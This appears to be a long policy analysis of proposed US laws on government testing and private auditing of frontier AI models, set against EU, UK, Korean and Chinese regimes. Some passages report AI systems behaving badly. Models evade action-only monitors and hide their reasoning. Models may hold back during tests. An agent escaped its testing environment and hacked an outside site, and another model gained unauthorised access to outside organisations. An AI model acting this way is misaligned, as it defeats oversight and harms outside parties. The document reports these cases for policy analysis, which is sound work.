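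A voluntary system is also unfair to careful companies. If one developer waits three weeks for test results and its rival does not, the careful one loses customers. A legal duty would impose the same wait on both.

The best objection to these powers is that companies may tell testers less once the results can hurt them. A developer that trusts CAISI might point out where its model behaves strangely. If CAISI could block the release, the developer's lawyers would probably review every message first.

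In the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots feared punishment, so NASA ran the reporting system instead. The FAA generally does not use those reports to punish pilots. The House CAISI bill similarly stops governments from using a company's information to regulate it.

However, airlines also have to pass compulsory inspections, so a regulator can use both methods. A model test depends less on candour than an accident report does, because testers with full access to a model can look for problems themselves, while a pilot may be the only person who knows about a near miss. Companies already have reason to fear the results of voluntary tests, since in June 2026 the government took two models off the market under a supposedly voluntary system. A law that stated when a bad result could lead to a ban might make them more willing to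 talk.

Political control is a more serious objection to a blocking power. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the department's new AI security official but lets the Secretary overrule that official. A Secretary could use the power against a company that had annoyed the president, or spare a friendly one. The bill guards against politically motivated blocks by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and court review. It does much less to prevent favoritism, because courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act.

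The FRONTIER Act also lets the government keep provisional orders from the public, because it requires publication only of final orders, with redactions. A provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days while the government had to tell only the company and Congress why. The government could at least disclose that the order exists and the type of risk involved.

Delay matters because models go out of date quickly and some help defenders find security flaws before criminals do. The harm from a delay depends on how Congress designs the waiting period. Under Warner's bill, the 21-day wait starts when the company hands over the weights, so a slow government tester cannot hold up a launch. Requiring companies to wait until testing is finished would be much riskier if the testers were short of staff.

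The House bill's $20 million and 15 experts would let CAISI do its present work somewhat better, as Bullock told Transformer, but would probably not let it test every new frontier model on a deadline. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by making companies pay auditors, but it gives the department only 180 days to write three sets of rules and authorises no general budget for the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the responsible official in a single line of its definitions.

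### Are the tests good enough to justify a ban?

A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually more informative than one that doesn't. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended network, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be safe, they may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have held back.

That last possibility is becoming harder to rule out. Testers often check whether a model is hiding something by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows.

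The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing software. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The findings mean that testers are losing one of their best ways of checking models. They do not show that models routinely cheat on safety tests, because the researchers told these models to escape.

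A law should not treat a passed test as proof of safety, for example by protecting the developer from lawsuits. Letting a failed test lead to a temporary restriction would be more reasonable, but even a failed test measures what a model can do under test conditions, not how much harm it will cause. CAISI's early evaluation of OpenAI's o1 showed that the model was better than its rivals at a set of hacking challenges, but the results did not show which score should keep a model off the market.

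The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no test can determine. They might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Because both estimates would be guesses, two competent auditors could easily disagree.

These problems weaken the case for requiring a license for every model, because officials would base approvals on tests that miss things. The case for compulsory testing is unaffected, since the government learns more from an imperfect test than from none. Emergency orders could still be justified when testers have demonstrated a specific danger that others can reproduce.

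The FRONTIER Act's rule on technical assessments is only partly right. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary has to prepare an assessment using only methods that the department has already published. If it has published none, the Secretary can ban a model without an assessment. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would thus have a reason not to publish any methods. Congress could fix this by requiring a technical assessment for every final order.

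### What would courts require?

A developer that lost months of sales to a government order would almost certainly sue. The court would first check whether Congress had clearly given the agency the power it used. Judges have not deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance.

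Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test because it describes the stop power in detail. An agency that tried to build a similar power out of general rulemaking language would struggle to pass. Bullock raises this problem with GAAIA, under which CAISI might try to write a rule requiring developers to follow their auditors' advice. The July text of the FRONTIER Act calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which an agency might cite for the same purpose, but the phrase appears in a section on licensing auditors, and a judge could easily read it as applying only to them. An explicit power to order corrections, like the one Trahan proposed in November, would avoid this dispute.

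The Constitution also guarantees due process, which normally requires a hearing before the government takes away someone's property, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately and hold the hearing later, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

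The FRONTIER Act is less generous to developers, who could wait 30 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims. The government would argue that a model takes longer to assess than a mine, which is a fair reason for a slow final decision but not for a month without any independent check. Congress could give developers the right to an interim decision within a week, which would add little burden and make the law easier to defend.

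If courts accepted xAI's argument that an AI model is a form of expression, the delay would matter even more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system partly because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision.

Once the case reached a judge, the government would have an advantage. The bill allows the court to overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court wrote that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". But judges defer to expertise that an agency has used, so an order that ignored the department's own testers would be easier to challenge.

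Testing also gives the government access to trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency disclosed the company's safety data and used it to assess rivals' products. The Court held that the data was property. The government might owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, but not if the law already allowed disclosure at that time. Congress can therefore require a company to share secrets as a condition of selling a product, but it should state in advance who will see them and for what purpose.

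The FRONTIER Act exempts audit reports from public records requests and lets developers set security rules for auditors, as long as those rules are narrow. Warner's bill carries a larger security risk because the NSA would hold the weights of every frontier model, and a spy who got into that store could steal them all. Government testers could avoid this risk by working on the developer's computers, although the developer might then be able to watch what they tried.

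### Where should the testers work?

NIST has the staff and the companies' trust, and Cantwell and Warner would both build on it. It already has some compulsory powers, which weakens the usual argument that giving it such powers would stop companies from cooperating on its voluntary standards. Under a 2002 law passed after the World Trade Center collapsed, NIST investigates major building failures and can issue subpoenas, but it cannot fine a builder or change a building code. Congress could similarly let CAISI require access to models and leave punishment to another body.

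GAAIA would move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department to keep NIST's other work separate from regulation. CAISI would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists to promote American business. Some lawmakers told Transformer's sources that, for this reason, they had considered other departments, including Energy, War and State.

The Energy Department has the strongest claim of the three because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has powerful computers and is used to handling secrets. But its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because they conflicted. CAISI has a milder form of the same problem, since it tests American AI and also promotes it abroad.

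An independent board would avoid that conflict, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) offers Congress a model. The NTSB investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but cannot ground an aircraft. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, partly so that it could criticise the Transportation Department. Warner's proposed risk board would have less freedom because it would be part of NIST.

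A board's independence from the president has become harder to guarantee. President Trump dismissed the transportation board's vice chairman in 2025, even though a statute allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the head of an agency with substantial executive power, but left more room to protect the members of expert boards without such power. Members of a board that could ban models would therefore have a weaker claim to protection from dismissal than members of one that could only test models and report the results.

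This favours splitting the work between an independent board, which could compel tests and publish warnings, and the Commerce Secretary, who would keep a narrow power to stop a model in an emergency. A Secretary who banned a model the board considered safe, or did not stop one it had called dangerous, would have to explain the decision to Congress and the public.

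## What powers have other governments given their evaluation bodies?

The European Union can make an AI company hand over its documents and model, and can order the model off the market. Britain has a bigger testing institute than the United States but has given it no legal powers. South Korea wrote its institute into law but gave the legal powers to a ministry. China makes companies pass an assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

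### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It puts duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, roughly the companies that American bills call developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with weapons. The Act presumes a model is in this most advanced category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these duties.

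Suppose the San Francisco company sells its latest model in Europe, and the AI Office suspects the company has underestimated how much the model helps hackers. The office will usually start with technical talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". If the company offers to add a safeguard, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

If the talks fail, the Commission can formally request documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act (European Commission online edition). The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. A company that ignores it can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

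Under Article 92, the office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this only if the documents did not show whether the company was complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, and at least as much access as the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

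The Commission chooses the outside experts, usually after an open call. It has to consider whether they share owners or staff with an AI company, and whether they had a contract with one in the past 12 months. The San Francisco company could object to an expert but not pick its own.

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the law calls these requests, under Article 101 the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

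Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can act sooner in an emergency. The July regulation lets it temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This power is the part of the system most open to legal challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention emergency orders. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power in rules meant to be procedural.

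The company can launch its model in Europe without a licence or other approval from the AI Office, and the office has to find a reason to intervene.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

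Until August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, much as CAISI does. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. OpenAI had offered access to a new model more readily. Before Anthropic agreed, a Commission spokesperson said that once the powers took effect, the Commission would "ensure" it got access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The approaching deadline may have helped change Anthropic's mind, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

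The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most seem to have received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

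In two accidents over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

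It is unclear whether the Act covers these accidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

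Congress could avoid this problem with a law that covers models before release, as the three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act partly do.

In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December it had announced no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine under these powers. The record so far shows that a regulator can get large American companies to answer questions, but not whether the AI Office would find a danger that a company had missed, or whether a withdrawal order would survive in court.

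The first of these may depend on staffing. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In November, three European groups complained in an open letter, also signed by the researcher Stuart Russell, that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to strengthen its ability to check those declarations.

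The comparison with the United States also has limits. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises are American, so Europe bears less of the economic cost of delaying a model. American courts would apply the First Amendment to a similar law. The AI Act also leaves national security to the member states, while national security is Washington's main reason for testing.

### Can EU countries add their own AI rules?

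The EU's AI Act is the closest foreign parallel to federal preemption, and it mostly limits how far member states can go with their own rules. According to its first recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". (Recitals introduce an EU law and guide judges, but are not binding.) *Recital 3*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, warns that differing national rules could fragment the EU's single market and leave companies unsure of the law, a concern American companies also raise.

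If France passed its own version of SB 53, the San Francisco company could argue that the Act leaves member states no room to legislate on the subject. The company would probably win, because the Act regulates the same risks and gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act leaves much national law in place. Its ninth recital (in Mishcon de Reya's copy) preserves national employment law and consumers' rights to compensation. Member states can also give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI, and set stricter limits on facial recognition in public. Italy passed its own AI law in 2025, which among other things made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes.

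The EU treaties also contain a kind of waiver. A country can ask the Commission for permission to adopt a new rule stricter than a single-market law, but it must present new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and show that it faces a problem specific to it. This waiver is much narrower than the Clean Air Act's waiver for California, and a country worried about AI-designed viruses would struggle to qualify.

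The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on a small share of AI systems and few or none on the rest, but its first recital, which limits national restrictions on AI, refers to AI systems in general. A country might therefore be unable to regulate a product that the Act barely regulates, even though no EU rule protects the public instead. GAAIA's broad phrase about "development" carries a similar risk. The Court of Justice could still read the recital narrowly and hold that the Act displaces national law only on matters it regulates.

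The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A member state that passed its own law to fill the gap could expect companies to challenge it, though the state might argue that an EU rule doesn't displace national law until it is in force. American states could be in the same position if Congress preempted their laws at once and then postponed the federal audits.

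Europe's experience is less useful for understanding the politics of preemption. When the EU wrote the AI Act, some countries had only explored national rules on AI, so there was little to displace. Congress, by contrast, would override three frontier laws that states have already passed, one of which has been in force for almost a year.

The EU's AI Act also makes each member country appoint authorities to enforce many of its rules on AI systems, and the Commission admits that enforcement depends on those authorities having enough resources. Under *Printz*, Congress cannot require states to enforce federal rules, so a federal regime would need its own staff or states that volunteered.

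### Britain's institute without legal powers

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department and has a budget of about £66 million a year. No statute created it, and it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to share them.

Although the institute is a voluntary body, by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. It shares its testing software, Inspect, for free and continues to publish its work, including findings this month on how hard new models are to monitor.

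The institute's access to models has been less reliable. In April 2024, six months after leading companies had promised to let governments test their models, Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute access before a release. In 2025, Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

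The Labour government promised to change this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, it said it would seek to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, and the institute continues to work by voluntary agreement.

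The case for a statute rests on episodes like the Gemini one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, has argued that the AI Security Institute needs legal powers to obtain models and information. The separate status Kyle proposed would also help, because a minister can currently change the institute's priorities without asking Parliament. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

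One argument against a strict law is that Britain has little leverage. It is a small market for companies based in California, which could respond by releasing their models later in Britain. Companies might also give a regulator less technical help. Ministers also had reason to hesitate because they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

The main lesson of the British case for Congress is that funding matters. The British institute has produced far more public research than CAISI with about eight times the budget, even though it has no power to compel anyone. Some of CAISI's weakness therefore comes from its funding and from the order to stop publishing, and Congress could fix both without making tests compulsory.

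However, the argument about leverage does not apply to the United States. An American developer can postpone a launch in Britain but can hardly avoid American law. Voluntary testing also means something different in the United States, where the government used export controls against a developer in June 2026. British officials have no comparable power over American developers, so the developers' cooperation with them is better evidence of what goodwill can achieve.

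### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute to study risks and develop ways of evaluating them. The institute had opened inside a state research centre in November 2024, so the Act gave an existing body a legal basis, as the bills to codify CAISI would.

South Korea's institute cannot compel anyone. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand records from the developer, inspect its premises and order it to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

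Like NIST's role in investigating building failures, this division shows that a government can establish a technical body in law without making it a regulator. But the Korean law has been in force for less than a year, and a $20,000 fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, so there is no evidence yet on whether the arrangement makes models safer. South Korea also has no states whose laws the Act could displace.

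China goes furthest in requiring tests before release. Under its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, so a government can run such a system on a large scale.

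The Chinese tests are easier to run than those proposed in American bills because they mostly check what a model says. A national standard has companies ask their model a list of questions it should refuse, many of them political, and count how often it does. A pass mark of 95% works for this, but no similar list would show whether a model could help someone design a new virus. An American law that made companies suppress political answers would also violate the First Amendment.

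### How independent are these bodies?

The table compares the four systems with CAISI.

| Body | Legal basis | Compulsory access | Power to act on results | Independence from ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Executive decision | No | None | Part of the Commerce Department |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act | Yes, including weights | Can require fixes or withdrawal, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Part of the Commission, which does not answer to any one national government |
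| AI Security Institute (UK) | Executive decision | No | None | Part of the science and technology department |
| AI safety institute (South Korea) | AI Basic Act | Only through the ministry | Ministry can order corrections, with small fines | Inside a state research centre; the science minister is responsible for it |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | 2023 Interim Measures and other rules | Yes, before launch | Can keep a service off the market | None |

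None of these governments has made its testers independent of politicians. The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so the office is not a separate legal body. Virkkunen, a politician, announces its enforcement steps herself. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which could give it a reason to treat an American company more leniently or more harshly.

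The EU has one safeguard that Congress could copy. The AI Act's panel of 60 independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Commission does not have to act on the alert or the request. An American version would be stronger if the Commerce Secretary had to answer each alert publicly within a fixed time.

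## How would accreditation of private AI assessors work?

Governments usually rely on private laboratories and certifiers to assess risky products, and on an accreditation body to check whether those organisations are competent and impartial. The main House proposals would set up a similar system for AI, in which the Commerce Department would license private assessors and the largest developers would have to hire them. But the assessors would start without agreed tests, and GAAIA, the first of the proposals, did not clearly require developers to fix the problems the assessors found.

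### How accreditation works for other products

Suppose a company makes painted toy trains. American law limits the lead in the paint to 90 parts per million, and the company must send samples to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. To qualify, the laboratory must be accredited by a body that reads its procedures, watches its staff work and checks its results on samples with a known lead content. The laboratory then tests the trains, and the company uses the results to certify that they meet the limit. If the company sells trains that exceed the limit, the commission can act against it.

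Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, publish standards for each level of this chain. The last two in the table apply only to AI.

| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Organisations that certify products, processes or services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want a certificate for the way they manage AI |
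| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that audit and certify those companies |

Each EU country has one national accreditation body. The United States has several private ones and the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which NIST runs. Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another and accept each other's decisions, so a laboratory in Vietnam can test toys for the American market.

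NVLAP accredits laboratories for specific kinds of tests. Its experts visit a laboratory before accrediting it and return regularly, and the laboratory pays a fee. NVLAP doesn't test or approve products. For voting machines, a 2002 law requires NIST to evaluate laboratories and recommend them to the Election Assistance Commission, which accredits them. The manufacturer hires one of these laboratories to test its machine against published federal guidelines, and the commission decides whether to certify the machine.

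### Testing, auditing and certifying

An assessor can test the San Francisco company's model, for example by having virologists try to get dangerous instructions out of it, or audit what the company's staff do. The assessor checks whether staff followed the company's safety framework in a compliance audit, and whether the framework is good enough in an adequacy audit.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard. Customers, insurers or courts may rely on it, so a mistaken certificate can do more harm than a mistaken private report.

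AI companies can already get certified by an accredited auditor. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an auditing firm accredited by the private American body ANAB, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers a company's management, such as who is responsible for AI risks and how often they review them, so a company can earn the certificate without any outsider testing whether its models could help someone make a virus.

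Illinois's AISMA requires a compliance audit. GAAIA would require both kinds of audit, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. Neither requires certification. GAAIA would let assessors run their own tests on a model, but CAISI had not yet written the rules that would determine whether they had to.

### Who would get a licence?

Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have CAISI license private AI assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would recommend corrections and check that the assessed company had made them, and how it would keep up with new technology. CAISI's director would also write rules on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and the minimum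 content of an audit.

In ordinary accreditation, such as that of laboratories that test toy paint, the government sets the lead limit and the laboratory shows that it can measure lead. GAAIA instead sets only a general goal, that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each assessor proposes its own way of judging whether a developer has met that goal.

Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the IVO idea, favours this arrangement because it does not "freeze a single testing method into statute". In Fathom's model, competing assessors improve their methods but are held to one public standard, and the government can revoke the licence of an assessor whose work is poor. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also prefers licensing assessors to writing detailed technical standards into law.

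I find this a convincing argument against putting benchmarks in a statute, since Congress could not update them fast enough, but a less convincing one for letting every assessor choose its own. If two assessors used different tests, the public could not tell whether one company's model was safer than another's. CAISI could reduce this problem by requiring a few shared tests and letting assessors choose the rest.

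The licensing test is also very demanding. The director would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation. Nobody can currently guarantee such mitigation, so a director who read "ensure" literally might not license any applicants.

The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act keeps most of this system but gives licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It also splits the audits. A licensed IVO would judge whether safety measures are adequate at the developers the bill calls "very large". An unlicensed auditor would check each year whether these developers, and the smaller ones that must publish a framework, had followed their frameworks.

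The bill describes the unlicensed auditors in almost the same words as AISMA and requires detailed rules only for the licensed ones. Bullock's complaint about the vague Illinois wording therefore also applies to these compliance audits.

The newer FRONTIER Act is fairer to honest assessors than GAAIA. Under GAAIA, an assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, so it could be punished for a developer's refusal to take its advice. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for an assessor that reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

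### One audit under GAAIA

Suppose GAAIA becomes law on 1 January 2027. The Commerce Secretary has until 2 March to set up CAISI under the new statute, and then three months to appoint a director. The director writes the licensing rules, for which the draft sets no deadline. An assessor applies, pays a fee and receives its licence in the autumn.

The San Francisco company has to hire a licensed assessor by 1 January 2028. It chooses this assessor, pays it, and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The company can limit access to protect trade secrets, but the limits must be narrow and the assessor has to describe any important ones in its report.

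The assessor finds that the company has followed its framework, but that the framework is too weak because it allows the company to rely on a filter that testers can easily get around. Once they do, the model gives useful help with making a virus. The assessor recommends a better filter. The assessor's lead partner signs the report, certifies that the firm has no conflict of interest, and sends the report to CAISI's director.

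The company then has 30 days to send the director its own report, which summarises the findings, describes what the company has done or plans to do about them, and includes the assessor's signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within another 14 days, the company must give the assessor a written account of the actions it has taken, "if any".

The company could reply that it has taken no action. The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, refusing access, not filing the post-audit report, not keeping records, or misrepresenting something important in the report. It does not list a penalty for keeping the weak filter. The director could order another audit, but it might only confirm that the company had not replaced the filter.

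Publicity might not help either, because GAAIA does not require anyone to publish the audit report and exempts it from public records requests. State attorneys general could ask for copies, but they could sue only over the same violations as the federal government.

The company would go through about four rounds of audits before section 112 expired on 1 January 2030.

### Closing the gap

The gap Bullock found mainly concerns adequacy audits. If an assessor discovers that the company has broken GAAIA's separate transparency rules, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department could also try to make a recommended safeguard compulsory through its rules on managing catastrophic risk, but courts would have to accept that Congress had clearly given it that power.

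Some in the industry thought the draft already went too far. Washington Examiner quoted a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same gap, but it puts more pressure on companies to follow the assessor's advice. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. The assessor would also have a broader duty to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk, covering any inadequate safeguard. GAAIA's version applies only if the danger comes from a breach of section 112, and keeping a weak filter might not be a breach.

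Trahan's November revisions would guarantee assessors access, have the government assign them to developers, and require them to recommend corrections, which the government could order the developers to make. The July text already required access, so government assignment is the bigger change. Trahan released a summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the procedure for assigning assessors was still unclear.

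The government has a good legal reason to issue the orders itself. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding working hours and wages for others. A company could make a similar objection if a private assessor made the final decision on how the company must change its model. The objection would be much weaker if the assessor only advised a federal official, who made the decision.

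### Legal protection and neutral assignment

Under an early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary. As an incentive, developers could have used the certificate as a defence if they were sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model.

Companies might well have volunteered for certification to get that protection. But if an assessor had missed a danger, people harmed by the model could have lost their legal claims. That seems like too much protection given the limits of today's tests. A state could instead let courts treat certification as evidence that the developer was careful, which an injured person could try to rebut.

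The two House bills protect the assessor from lawsuits instead of the developer. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this protection is that a single disaster could bankrupt a small assessor, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But with little threat of lawsuits, the government would have to rely mostly on licensing to keep assessors careful.

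The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) concentrates on who chooses and pays the assessor. Its September proposal would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A company could then no longer pick an auditor it expected to be lenient. (How much that matters is a question for the next section.)

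The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have those agencies oversee private auditors. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse too, and a president could try to influence audits by pressuring whoever assigned them. The fee is another weakness, because a company that feared a bad result could decline to opt in unless Congress made audits compulsory or offered companies something in return.

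### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's system for certifying medical devices is the nearest working example. A company that makes software to find tumours on scans generally needs a certificate from a "notified body" before it can sell the software in the EU. Most notified bodies are private organisations. A national authority and experts from the European Commission and other member states examine each one. The national authority then designates the body for particular types of device and notifies the Commission.

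The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body. The body reviews the technical documents, inspects the manufacturer's quality controls and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. It audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes unannounced visits. If the manufacturer stops meeting the rules, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer can no longer sell the device. GAAIA has no comparable automatic consequence.

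Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless their government accepts liability or does the assessments itself. The House bills would give assessors immunity instead.

The EU's AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need a notified body. Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can assess their own compliance. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the San Francisco company would not need a notified body's certificate for its latest model.

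The table compares these systems with the American law and bills.

| Scheme | Who approves assessors | Who selects and pays | What they assess | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AISMA | Nobody | Developer | Compliance | Public summary; Attorney General can seek a penalty for violations |
| GAAIA | CAISI | Developer | Compliance and adequacy | Developer must respond, with no clear duty to fix the problem |
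| FRONTIER Act (July text, very large developers) | Under secretary of commerce | Developer | Adequacy, with a separate compliance audit by an unlicensed auditor | Developer must respond and publish a summary; emergency order possible |
| California's SB 813 (early version) | State attorney general | Developer | Models, for voluntary certification | No certificate, so no special legal defence |
| EU notified bodies (medical devices) | National authority | Manufacturer | Product and quality controls | No certificate, so no sale |

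Europe's experience also shows how long it can take to build up enough assessors. In 2017 the EU tightened its medical device rules and made existing notified bodies apply again. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. The EU then postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals.

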